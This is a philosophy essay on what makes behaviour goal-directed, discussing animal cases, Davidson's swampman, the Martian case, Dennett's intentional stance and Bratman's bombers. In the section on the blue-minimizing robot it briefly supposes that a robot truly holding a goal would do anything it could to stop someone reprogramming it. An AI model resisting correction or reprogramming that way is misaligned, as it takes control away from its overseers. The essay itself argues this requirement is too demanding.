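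Dretske thinks learned behaviour has a better claim than inherited behaviour to be something the animal does for a reason. This is because selection explains why a pond is full of frogs that strike well, but any one frog strikes well because of the genes it got from its parents. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, that rule explains why everyone in the choir sings in tune, but it does not explain why one member, Maria, does, which might be explained by her singing lessons.

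Selection did affect which genes the frog's parents had to pass on, but the frog's own successes and failures still played no part, so the difference that interests Dretske remains. Not everyone gives this difference so much weight. Okasha reports that Ernst Mayr distinguished "closed" programs, whose instructions are fixed by the genes, from "open" ones that experience can modify, and thought both could make behaviour goal-directed.

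A learned routine can become as inflexible as an inherited one. Someone who has typed the same password for years may find her fingers finishing it on the wrong screen. On Dretske's view, the routine got its direction while she was learning it, and it can keep that direction even if she no longer notices mistakes. (Whether she would stop if the outcome lost its value is a separate question.)

Patrick Butlin extends Dretske's idea to computer systems in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). In supervised learning, a system learns to give better answers to individual inputs, whereas in reinforcement learning, its outputs affect which inputs it gets next, and training favours outputs that lead to good results over a series of steps. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement are therefore agents with goals, while those trained by supervised learning are not. If he is right,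 a system could keep its goals after training ends, even though its failures no longer change its behaviour.

### The goose that goes on without its egg

The greylag goose is a good test of these accounts because part of its behaviour responds to error and part does not. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) describes how it retrieves eggs. When a goose on her nest sees an egg outside it, she first does what the online textbook page *Konrad Lorenz* calls a "double take". She then stretches out her neck, puts her bill over the egg and pulls it towards her. An egg does not roll straight, so she also moves her bill from side to side to stop it slipping away.

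If someone takes the egg away while the goose is retrieving it, she keeps pulling her bill back to the nest. Her sideways movements stop because there is no wobbling egg to trigger them. According to a quiz question from the textbook publisher Macmillan, the sideways movements continue too, but this misses the contrast in the title of Lorenz and Tinbergen's 1938 paper. They wanted to separate the fixed pull from the "taxis", a movement steered by a stimulus.

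On Millikan's account, the goose's pull and the sideways movements that balance the egg have the same goal, because geese that pulled and balanced their eggs in this way got more of them back to the nest. Even when the egg has gone, the pull is still for retrieving it, just as a sperm cell is still for fertilising an egg it never reaches. If behaviour needed correction to be goal-directed, the sideways movements would be directed at getting the egg back, but the pull might not be. That would be an odd way to divide a single retrieval, since balancing the egg would be useless if the goose didn't also pull it.

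The goose may have been correcting its movement in that direction, even though the pull continues without the egg. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, simulates a control system, which acts to keep some variable at a chosen value. If that variable suddenly disappears, as the egg does, the system keeps moving much as the goose does. The simulation shows that a corrected movement can continue after its object has gone, though not that geese work this way.

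### The digger wasp

Philosophers more often cite the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of a mindless routine. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the standard version in 1963. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again without it. According to Wooldridge, this once happened 40 times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett returned to the story repeatedly over 30 years.

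*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Wooldridge probably took his account from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book reports that an American *Sphex* eventually dragged its prey straight in, but Wooldridge left this out. Fabre's own results were mixed too, and later researchers found large differences between species and between individual wasps.

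| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated her visit 40 times, but wasps in another colony dragged the cricket in after a few trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on several days, always dragged the prey in after at most seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp dragged the caterpillar in |
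| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Jane Brockmann's study was the most systematic. She put the prey in 15 places, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Finally she put it where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always took it in. Because the test ended there, it could not show whether the 12 most persistent wasps would have gone on forever. When she tested 14 wasps again, 4 stayed in the loop and 5 broke out of it.

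The visits may also be less pointless than they look. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn to turn outside. Brockmann thought the visits help keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow. Some visits to the nest really are inspections. Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* females, which look after several nests at once, check how far each larva has grown and how many caterpillars it has left, then adjust how much food they bring for the rest of that day and even the next.

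One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, also solved a natural version of the problem. Six times she put her caterpillar by the entrance, and it slid away before she could grab it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, pulled it up above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned.

So *Sphex* is a poor example of an animal that never corrects for failure. Many of these wasps change their behaviour, though often only after several attempts. But the wasps that kept repeating their visits still help in comparing theories. If acting for a goal requires adjusting after repeated failure, perhaps only some of Brockmann's wasps were trying to get the prey into the nest. On a selection-based account, they all had the same goal, because they inherited the routine from ancestors that used it to feed their young. The selection-based account is more plausible, since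 all the wasps took the prey in when it was where they expected it.

### Functions of parts and goals of animals

Even if selection gives something a function, it may not give an animal a goal. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. But antlers are not behaviour, and Okasha thinks that for behaviour, function and goal usually coincide, so it makes little difference whether we call attracting mates the function of a bird's dance or its goal. We can also usually restate the goal of a behaviour as the goal of the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, that is the swallow's goal in flying south.

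This view works well for swallows, but less well for reflexes. Blinking presumably exists because it protects the eye, but a person who blinks at a puff of air isn't trying to protect her eyes. When a donkey curls back its top lip, it exposes an organ for sensing pheromones, and Tugby says that exposing the organ is the function of the movement. We would need to know more about the donkey before concluding that it curls its lip in order to expose the organ.

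Dretske's requirement of learning helps with the blink but does not solve the whole problem, because parts of an animal can learn too. After an infection, the immune cells that recognised it multiply, so the body responds faster next time. Past results shape the response within a single lifetime, but we would not say that the person produces antibodies in order to fight the infection.

One response is to start from the whole animal instead. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs survey theories that treat organisms as agents acting on their own behalf. According to one of these, the Organizational Approach, an organism uses energy to maintain the structures that channel that energy, so its activity is aimed at its own continuation. A part then has a function if it helps to maintain the whole. Tugby also argues that functions depend on goals. If so,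 we cannot explain an animal's goals by the functions of its behaviour, as Millikan tries to.

A supporter of Millikan could instead give history a limited role. Selection would explain what the blink, the lip curl and the migration are directed at, and some other theory would explain which of them the animal itself does. This seems right, since we need the same two kinds of explanation for pupils and platelets.

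### Selected for one outcome, seeking another

A further problem is that the effect for which selection favoured a behaviour may not be the animal's goal, even when the behaviour clearly belongs to the animal. Wright (1973) described freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Because they respond to artificial lights, he thought their goal was to keep the light around them constant, but he thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says that the biology is slightly different, and that the benefit is probably avoiding predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because if an experimenter used a lamp to lure the plankton towards a predator, they would presumably follow the light. Selection favoured the movement because it kept plankton away from predators, but they do not seem to be trying to escape predators.

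Okasha allows that function and goal can differ when the benefit merely accompanies the goal, as safety accompanies a certain level of light. He is more doubtful that they differ when the benefit is a consequence of the goal. Getting an egg back into the nest leads to a gosling, and if selection favoured geese for producing goslings, it also favoured them for getting eggs back. Which of these we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. This answer is reasonable, but it means we may not be able to tell from selection alone which of several linked outcomes the goose is acting for.

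Bennett objects more directly to appealing to history. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, but we discover that it simply makes a certain muscle movement whenever it detects a certain smell. Bennett thinks we should then stop explaining its behaviour by a goal, since the rule connecting smell and movement covers the same cases and is more basic. He adds that it is "quite irrelevant" whether the animal inherited the rule or learned it.

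Dretske's distinction between triggers and connections partly answers Bennett. The rule links the smell to the movement, but it does not explain why the animal has this rule rather than one that sends it towards leopards. The rule's history explains that, and escape from leopards is part of the explanation. But Bennett's question is whether anything about leopards explains what the animal does now. If the animal would make the same movement when the movement led straight to the leopard, it is hard to say that it is trying to escape, even though escape is why it has the rule.

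Millikan herself seems to accept such a gap. In a 2004 passage that Keijzer quotes, she remarks that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity". Keijzer's history casts doubt on her claim about the wasp, but her distinction does not depend on that claim. Behaviour can have a purpose that the animal does not represent, and in that case the animal has no aim.

### A duplicate without a history

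In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp. His body is destroyed, and the tree, by coincidence, becomes an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it has no thoughts, because it lacks the history that would give its words and inner states their meaning.

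The copy is a difficult case for the view that behaviour gets its goals only from selection or learning. Suppose the copy reaches for a cup, and somebody slides the cup to the left. Its hand follows the cup, just as Davidson's would have. But no ancestor of the copy ever reached for anything, and the copy has never learned anything, so on this view its reaching has no goal. The goose pulling at empty air would be more goal-directed than the copy, even though the copy can correct its movements as well as any person.

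Millikan accepts that the copy has no functions in her sense. Her definition is meant to identify what real functions have in common, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and not to describe what people ordinarily mean by "function" or "purpose". An imaginary coincidence is therefore no more a counterexample to her definition than an imaginary liquid that looks like water is to the chemists' discovery. This is a good defence of a biological theory of functions, but it is less convincing as a reply about goals, because the copy's reach seems to have everything that interests us in a reach except its past.

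Dretske's supporters can add that the copy would soon start to learn. If it tried a stiff door and found that lifting the handle worked, its next attempt would have a history of learning behind it. But it would be surprising if the copy had a goal on its second attempt and not on its first.

Koons contrasts Millikan's backward-looking account with a forward-looking one by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987), on which a trait has a function if it tends to help its owner survive. The copy's reaching would then have a function immediately, because it helps the copy get food and drink. The Organizational Approach gives a similar result, since the copy's body starts maintaining itself as soon as it exists. But neither proposal relies on past correction, so someone who adopts one needs another explanation of how a routine that no longer helps its owner can still have a goal.

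The simplest way to avoid the problem is to treat history as one source of direction rather than the only one. This does not affect Millikan's explanation of the goose, which requires only that selection can give behaviour a goal. The copy could then be directed at the cup because of how it is organised now. But Davidson's own present organisation might also be enough to explain why he reaches for a cup. In that case, selection would explain how people came to have goals without being part of what it is to have one.

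## The view that a goal is whatever best explains the behaviour

We usually work out what someone is acting for by looking for a goal that makes sense of what she does. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that explaining an action by its goal cannot be reduced to explaining it by its causes. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having one. On both views, an agent's readiness to correct its behaviour is evidence that it has a goal, but is not part of what having a goal is. An agent that never corrects its behaviour might therefore still have a goal, but we would need other evidence of it.

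### Goals instead of causes

Davidson's argument for causes rests largely on a challenge to explain, without them, what makes a reason the one a person acted on. People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, describes Sehon's example of Heidi, who lifts a heavy book to the top of a bookshelf. She wants both to put the book where it belongs and to strengthen her biceps. Suppose she lifts it only to put it away. Davidson thought the only way to distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had was to say that her desire to put the book away caused her to lift it.

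Wilson's *The Intentionality of Human Action* (1980, revised 1989) gives a different answer. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson thinks that what connects Heidi's desire to her action is that she acts for the purpose of satisfying it. This roughly means that she intends this very movement to put the book away. Fischer (1984), reviewing the 1980 edition, compares such an intention to a belief about a particular thing. Wilson denies that we can analyse this intention as a general one that Heidi forms beforehand and that then causes her to act.

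Fischer is not convinced that we need intentions of this special kind, because a causal analysis seems to account for the same facts about acting intentionally. He adds that if a light comes on in some odd way, Wilson has as much trouble as Davidson in saying whether the agent turned it on intentionally.

On Wilson's account, an agent can act for a goal even if it cannot correct what it has started. The woman who releases the model boat intends this launch to get the boat to the landing stage, so she acts for that goal. But the account helps little when we don't already know what the agent intends.

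### How Sehon identifies a goal

In *Teleological Realism*, Sehon (2005) agrees with Wilson that everyday explanations of behaviour cite its purpose rather than an earlier state that caused it. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, Sehon (2008) says that we choose between such explanations by looking for a theory that fits what the agent does and presents her as being as rational as possible. Her behaviour should be a suitable way of reaching the goal, given her circumstances and beliefs, and the goal should be of value to her.

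In his example, ten-year-old Josephine wants to play outside, and her father tells her that her shoes are upstairs. When she runs upstairs, we conclude she is going to get her shoes, and we expect she would have gone to the kitchen if she had thought they were there. If she comes back with a toy and no shoes and says she didn't hear her father, we change our minds. If her beliefs were strange enough, she could also have been going upstairs to become Pope. That explanation fits her movements, but we reject it because it makes so little sense of her.

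The same method answers Davidson's challenge. If Heidi is putting the book away, she would not have lifted it to the top shelf if it had belonged on the bottom one, whereas she would have lifted it anyway if she is exercising.

Sehon also uses what people would have done in different circumstances to show that some behaviour has no goal. He blushes when somebody tells an embarrassing story about him. Even if blushing served one of his purposes, he would still have blushed if it hadn't, so he concludes that his blushing is not goal-directed.

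Other cases are less clear-cut. People with a genetic defect that makes them insensitive to the hormone leptin feel ravenous nearly all the time. Sehon imagines one of them eating a bag of cookies. She would have eaten them almost regardless of how much she had already eaten or how bad they were for her. She still eats to satisfy her hunger, but because her behaviour responds so little to what matters most to her, he thinks it is goal-directed to a lesser degree. A severe drug addict's behaviour is even less goal-directed. Still, the addict would not take the drug if the urge disappeared, whereas someone struck by lightning collapses whatever she wants.

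None of these tests requires an agent to correct a movement once it has started. If the landing stage had been on the other bank, the woman would have pointed her boat there, and if she had not cared where it went, she would not have launched it as she did. She therefore passes Sehon's test, even though she cannot correct the boat's course after letting go.

Reliability also does not help something that fails the test. We could credit a rock with a single desire, to obey the laws of physics, and it would satisfy that desire every time. Sehon replies that it is unclear why this would be of value to a rock, and that an agent needs a complex set of goals, "a life".

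It is unclear how much these counterfactuals can show. A reviewer of Sehon's 2016 book *Free Will and Action Explanation* imagines that Joe turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out. This seems to show that he was trying to scare the cat. But perhaps he was trying to annoy his wife, and would have turned it up to scare the cat only if she had been out.

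Sehon holds that facts about people's goals make such counterfactuals true. The reviewer objects that the counterfactual about Joe seems to depend on which reasons he had. But the example is a bigger problem for anyone who defines goals by counterfactuals, since Sehon can treat this counterfactual as one piece of evidence among many. He does have to be more careful about blushing, though, because someone who would have done the same thing without a certain goal may still have that goal. Blushing differs from Joe's case because Sehon would have blushed even if it served no goal at all, while Joe always had some reason to reach for the radio.

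### Norm and the Martians

In *Goal-Directed Action* (2000), Alfred Mele objects to Wilson with a case that Baril quotes at length and that Sehon and Mele have argued about ever since. Norm starts climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. When he is halfway up, Martians who have read his mind and know his plan take over. They shut down parts of his brain so that he cannot even try to climb, and they move his body with rays while making it seem to him that he is climbing normally. If he changed his plan, they would give him back control at once.

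Norm's body passes Sehon's test. It does what a man fetching his hat would do, and if the hat had been in the garden, the Martians would have walked him there instead. We can add that they would steady him if the ladder wobbled. Norm then achieves his aim, would have achieved a different one if he had had it, and does not depend on everything going smoothly. Yet Mele thinks Norm isn't climbing the ladder, because the Martians are controlling his body.

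In 2005, Sehon replied that whether Norm is acting depends on how reliable the Martians are. If they have made an "ironclad promise" to move Norm exactly as he plans, he is acting, although by an unusual route. To support this, Sehon imagines that Norm is about to shoot his philosophy professor when the Martians take over and make his body do it. We would hold Norm responsible for shooting the professor, and not just for planning to. If the Martians might instead have done whatever they liked with him, Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting, because his behaviour is not a suitable way of reaching his goal. In many similar circumstances, it would have led to a different outcome.

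Mele rejected both parts of this reply in 2010. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the shooting but does not do it, and Norm's responsibility could be of the same kind. To answer the point about the Martians' unreliability, suppose they could have interfered but leave Norm alone, and he climbs the ladder by himself. They might still have sent him somewhere else in countless ways, so by Sehon's reasoning he is not climbing. Mele is surely right that he is. Like Frankfurt's hidden intervener, Martians who do nothing don't stop Norm from acting just because they could have interfered.

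Sehon replied in 2016 that the hired killer's client at least did something, namely hire him, whereas on Mele's description Norm did nothing. Baril adds that if Norm claimed he had merely let the shooting happen, we would think he was making excuses. But in Sehon's story, Norm was already picking up the gun to carry out his plan to kill someone when the Martians intervened. That is enough to explain why we blame him, whether or not he pulled the trigger. The reviewer of *Free Will and Action Explanation* also points out that people who think Norm didn't act will not agree that he is responsible for the trigger being pulled.

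Sehon's other example is more persuasive. Jane's right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put one device in her skull, which detects when she is about to move the finger, and another in the finger itself. A computer passes signals between them over Wi-Fi, and the finger moves just as she planned. Sehon says we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that the computer moves the finger. But this would imply that someone who can walk only with an electronic implant in her spine is not really walking, which is hard to accept.

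If Jane acts and Norm does not, we need to explain the difference. Baril suggests that a person's control over her body is indirect if it requires somebody to perform an action. Norm's control is indirect because he can stop climbing only because the Martians would then stop moving him. Jane's is direct because the devices don't perform actions. Baril therefore thinks that Norm would be acting if the Martians behaved like robots.

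This improves on reliability, but Bishop's patient also depends on somebody else's action. An assistant holds the wires to his muscles together, yet he seems to move his own arm. A better explanation may be that the assistant does not choose the patient's movements, whereas the Martians do choose Norm's, even though they always choose what he wants.

Mele therefore seems right that behaviour can fit an agent's aim in all the ways Sehon requires without being something the agent does. But the case does not show that Norm's movements lack a goal, because the Martians move him up the ladder to get him to his hat. Sehon's test correctly identifies what the movements are for and is wrong only about who is making them. The test can still provide good evidence about the woman with the boat, since nobody else is moving her hands.

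### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett is less concerned with who is acting. His book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can take the physical stance and predict from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. We can take the design stance and assume that it will work as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves.

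On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as an agent really has beliefs and goals. One might object that a lectern would then have the goal of staying where it is, since that goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. Dennett replies that we could already predict this without treating the lectern as an agent, so doing so gains us nothing. He could say the same about a log that a river carries to a landing stage.

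The intentional stance is most useful when behaviour is adaptable, according to a review of Mark Okrent's *Rational Animals*. Suppose a situation has ten features that can each take two values, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. If a system reaches the same outcome in all of them but has to do something different each time, a full list of what it does has 1,024 entries. Anyone who knows the system's goal and what would work in each situation can predict its behaviour without the list. But if the system does the same thing in every situation, the list has one entry, and mentioning a goal makes it no shorter. Attributing a goal may also make our predictions worse, because we will expect the system to do something sensible in the situations where its one response fails.

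This is why a reliable system that never corrects itself is a hard case for Dennett. We can predict its behaviour equally well from its goal or its mechanism while it succeeds, but better from its mechanism when it fails. A digger wasp that never stopped inspecting her burrow would be an example.

The verdict does not apply to every agent that cannot correct a movement. We need to know that the woman wants her boat to reach the stage to predict where she will point it if somebody moves the stage or a crosswind starts. Once she has let go, we can predict the boat's course from its direction and the current.

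### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a system of this kind. A robot moves forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera, fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough, and moves on. Anyone watching would think its goal was to rid the world of blue objects, and might guess that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

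Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, which has no effect. If somebody covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot shoots at yellow things instead. It doesn't try to stop anyone from fitting the lens, and it doesn't adjust its aim afterwards.

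Suppose the robot's camera registers blue 1,000 times, ten of those times because of a hologram. The rule "it fires at whatever registers as blue" predicts its behaviour correctly all 1,000 times. Someone who thinks the robot is trying to reduce the amount of blue, and who can tell when firing would do so, predicts correctly 990 times and is wrong about the holograms. In a building where holograms accounted for 300 of the 1,000, she would be right only 700 times.

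She could try to keep the goal by adding exceptions. Alexander considers the goal of minimizing whatever the robot's current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. He calls this overfitting because it matches the known cases without capturing what produces them. We would know which exceptions to add only because we had already read the program. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who built it had the goal of destroying blue things.

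A better defence of the claim that it has the goal is that the robot has false beliefs. A person who did not know she was wearing an inverting lens would also shoot at yellow things while trying to hit blue ones, so shooting at the wrong things is compatible with having the goal. But she would soon notice that something was wrong, or at least somebody could tell her. To keep our predictions accurate, we would have to attribute to the robot an unchangeable belief that whatever looks blue is blue, and such a belief adds nothing to the rule in its program.

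Dennett gives a reason why this argument need not apply to people, even though physics could in principle predict everything they do as well. He argues that someone who predicted human behaviour only by physics would miss something real. A person can order shares by phone, by letter or in countless other ways, which involve different movements but have the same purpose. The robot is different because its rule is already simple, and someone who knows only the rule has not missed any wider pattern in what the robot does.

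### The reply from control theory

One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that the robot does have a goal, because it is a control system for keeping the number of blue objects at zero. On this account, any blue object is an error, which the robot reduces by firing its laser. If the laser can't destroy some of the objects, the robot is still a control system, but it faces a disturbance it can't overcome. The commenter thought that denying the robot a goal because it runs a program was like denying it one because it is made of atoms.

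Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects, and that the program and the supposed goal lead to different predictions. This is a good answer to the comparison with atoms, because a complete description of the robot's atoms would also predict that it shoots at the hologram, and so would count against the goal in the same way.

The commenter replied that whether something is a control system depends on its surroundings as well as its program. A thermostat on a workbench is just a switch that responds to the temperature of its sensor, but in a room it keeps the temperature steady by turning the heating on and off. Likewise, the robot in its normal setting does correct one kind of error, so it is wrong to say that it never corrects. If a shot misses and the object is still in view, the object will register as blue on the next sweep, and the robot will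 fire again.

But the thermostat also shows that the commenter chose the wrong variable. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder while the sensor stays at the same temperature. The thermostat controls the temperature at the sensor, and it controls the temperature of the room only if the two rise and fall together. By the same reasoning, the robot controls the amount of blue in its camera image. When somebody fits the lens, the robot keeps removing things that register as blue, which are now yellow things.

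This narrower goal predicts the robot's behaviour with the lens and makes its shots at the hologram count as failed attempts. But if we expect the robot to pursue this goal by any means available, we would also expect it to cover its own camera, which it would never do. Alexander does expect something like this of a real goal, since he says that a robot that truly had the goal of killing terrorists would do anything it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it.

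Requiring a system to protect its goal from being taken away is too demanding, because few animals would then have goals. A dog that wants its dinner, for example, does nothing to stop a vet from giving it a drug that will take away its appetite. More plausibly, the robot has a very limited goal, and attributing that goal to it adds little to what we could already predict from its program. On Dennett's view, a system that did not even fire again after a miss would have a weaker claim to having a goal.

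Alexander also imagines giving the robot a module with human-level intelligence that can learn about the robot only by watching it. The module might decide that its own aim was to rid the world of blue. In ordinary surroundings, the robot's behaviour would match that aim, much as Norm's climbing matches his. Once somebody fitted the lens, the module would know that the laser was hitting the wrong things but could do nothing about it. It would have had no influence before then either, because the laser would have fired at the same things whatever the module wanted. Norm could at least have made the Martians stop by changing his mind.

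## Would the agent adjust if the outcome failed or lost its value?

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his shoes. He doesn't intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he gives no thought to how to do it. If they came through the race undamaged, he would not scrape them on the kerb. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* draws a similar distinction in terms of failure. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but its success does not depend on whether a foreseen side effect occurs.

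An agent that would do nothing if its outcome failed seems as indifferent to that outcome as the marathon runner is to wearing down his shoes. This is probably the strongest reason to deny that the agent was pursuing the outcome. It doesn't depend on any theory of guidance, and it applies however reliable the outcome is, since shoes wear down in every marathon.

### Two bombers

The best-known case of this kind comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorizing the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot, but has decided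 that destroying the plant is worth it. Bratman thinks that Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children, even if he kills them intentionally.

Suppose that shortly before take-off both pilots learn that a bus has taken the children to a village ten kilometres away. Strategic Bomber flies to the plant as planned, and is probably relieved. Terror Bomber has to go to the village instead, or find some other way of terrorizing people. Both pilots had expected the children to die, but only Terror Bomber changes his plan when it looks as if they won't.

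Bratman explains the difference by what intentions do, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) briefly lists the roles he has in mind. An agent who intends something has to work out how to achieve it. Her intention rules out conflicting plans, and she keeps track of whether her attempts are succeeding.

Terror Bomber's intention to kill the children plays all three roles. He has to find out when the school is full. If his commander suggests dropping leaflets telling civilians to leave, he has to object, because the children would leave too. When the bus takes them to the village, he goes after them. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to know when the school is full, and he can agree to the leaflets as long as they don't alert the plant's defences.

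Of the three roles, only keeping track of success resembles correction. The other two affect what Terror Bomber does before he takes off. If he were flying above thick cloud with a broken radio, he could not find out that the children had gone, and he would bomb an empty school. But he would still have planned the raid around killing them, so his failure to respond in the air would not make their deaths a side effect.

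Philosophers usually discuss the bombers in connection with the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as a means. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology behind the distinction, not the moral principle. The psychological difference could be real even if the doctrine were false.

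### Doubts about the bombers

Di Nucci thinks the example doesn't specify enough. Bratman concedes that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only way of weakening Enemy. This possibility may matter to anyone who wants to show that Strategic Bomber is the better person. It matters less for deciding what he is acting for, because what he would have done without a plant to bomb does not change his plan for this raid.

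In a more difficult version, both pilots have the same beliefs. Each thinks that killing the children would weaken Enemy and that destroying the plant would too, and each knows that on this raid he cannot do one without the other. Di Nucci asks what could then make their intentions differ. He compares the pilots to someone who has overwhelming reason to take one or the other of two equally good options, and simply picks one.

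If that is what happened, the test is less reliable. When the bus leaves, Terror Bomber could follow the children, but he could also bomb the plant, which he thinks would also weaken Enemy. He would then do exactly what Strategic Bomber does, even though he had been planning to kill the children until that moment. People with a good alternative often abandon a means at the first difficulty, so giving up on something does not show that it was never part of the plan.

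In *Ethics Without Intention*, a review of Di Nucci's book of the same name, Tully (2015) describes another objection. Di Nucci argues that asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances cannot separate means from side effects, because neither has any value apart from what it leads to. Terror Bomber, for example, does not want the children dead for its own sake. He would be just as satisfied if he could terrorize people by making them believe the children were dead.

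The test works for means if we specify that the end fails along with the means. If the children survived and the population panicked anyway, neither pilot would do anything more. If the children survived and nobody panicked, Terror Bomber would have to try something else, while Strategic Bomber would be content as long as he had destroyed the plant.

Even then, the test can give uncomfortable results. Tully retells Philippa Foot's case, in which one of a group of cave explorers gets stuck in the exit while water rises behind him. The others can escape only by blowing him out with dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to clear the way, not to kill him. If he somehow survived the explosion, they would leave him alone, so according to the test his death is not one of their goals. Foot thinks supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse. It may be a bad excuse, but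 it could still correctly describe what the explorers are acting for, since all they need is a clear exit.

### Two video games

Bratman also argues that a person can pursue a target without intending to hit it. He imagines playing a video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts he will succeed. If his skill brings the missile to the target in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally.

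Since he is ambidextrous, he now plays two such games at once, one with each hand. In the last version, the two games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. If he is about to hit both, the machines shut down. He knows this, and hitting either target earns a reward.

It can be sensible to play both games. Suppose he has a 20% chance of getting each missile to its target, and how he does in one game doesn't affect the other. If he plays only one, he wins 20% of the time. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The machines shut down only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, if his chance in each game is *p*, playing both is better when 2*p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which is true whenever *p* is less than a half.

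Suppose the player hits target 1. Bratman thinks that he hits it intentionally, just as he did in the single game. If this required intending to hit target 1, he would also have to intend to hit target 2, because his attitude to both is the same. He would then have two intentions that he knew he could not both carry out. Bratman considers this irrational, because intentions help us coordinate what we do, and they can't do this unless they fit together into a plan that we believe is possible. But the player is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither target, and perhaps intends only to try to hit each.

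One could reply that the player intends to hit one of the two targets, and that this is also what he does intentionally. Bratman agrees that this would be true of someone who fired a single shot at two targets close together, hoping to hit either. But the player makes a separate attempt on each target. He adjusts each missile according to what he sees of its target, and seeing that he has hit target 1 ends his attempt on it.

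The player therefore has an aim for each target, since he represents hitting it as something to bring about. He can have both aims at once, whereas intending to hit one target would rule out intending to hit the other. This is a problem for the claim that someone who is indifferent to failing at something doesn't have it as a goal. Whether the player minds missing target 2 depends on how the other game is going. Once he has hit target 1 and earned the reward, he doesn't care that he has failed to hit target 2. He knew from the start that this might happen, but until then he was trying to hit target 2 and would have corrected the missile if it had drifted off course.

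On Bratman's rough account, it is enough for hitting a target intentionally that the player wants to hit it, for that reason intends to try, and through his skill hits it in the way he was trying to. These conditions don't include correction, though a supporter of guidance could point out that the player's corrections are part of Bratman's case for saying that he pursues each target. Bratman also borrows Davidson's example of a person who tries to make ten carbon copies on a typewriter but doubts that he will manage it. Presumably he can't see the tenth sheet while typing, so he can't strike the keys harder if it is coming out faint. If all ten copies are legible because he typed hard enough, he has made ten copies intentionally.

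### Giving up, and adjusting for something else

Asking what an agent would do about a failure sometimes correctly identifies the agent's goal. Shepherd borrows Myles Brand's example of two people who follow the same recipe, one because she wants a cake and the other because she wants to test the recipe. They do the same things until something goes wrong. If the cake starts to burn, the first can turn down the oven, but the second should leave it alone because rescuing the cake would spoil the test.

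The test works less well for people who don't care much about the outcome. A man in an armchair throws a ball of paper at a wastepaper basket. If it misses, he will leave it on the floor and go on reading. He is still obviously throwing at the basket. If the basket had been on the other side of the room, he would have thrown the paper that way.

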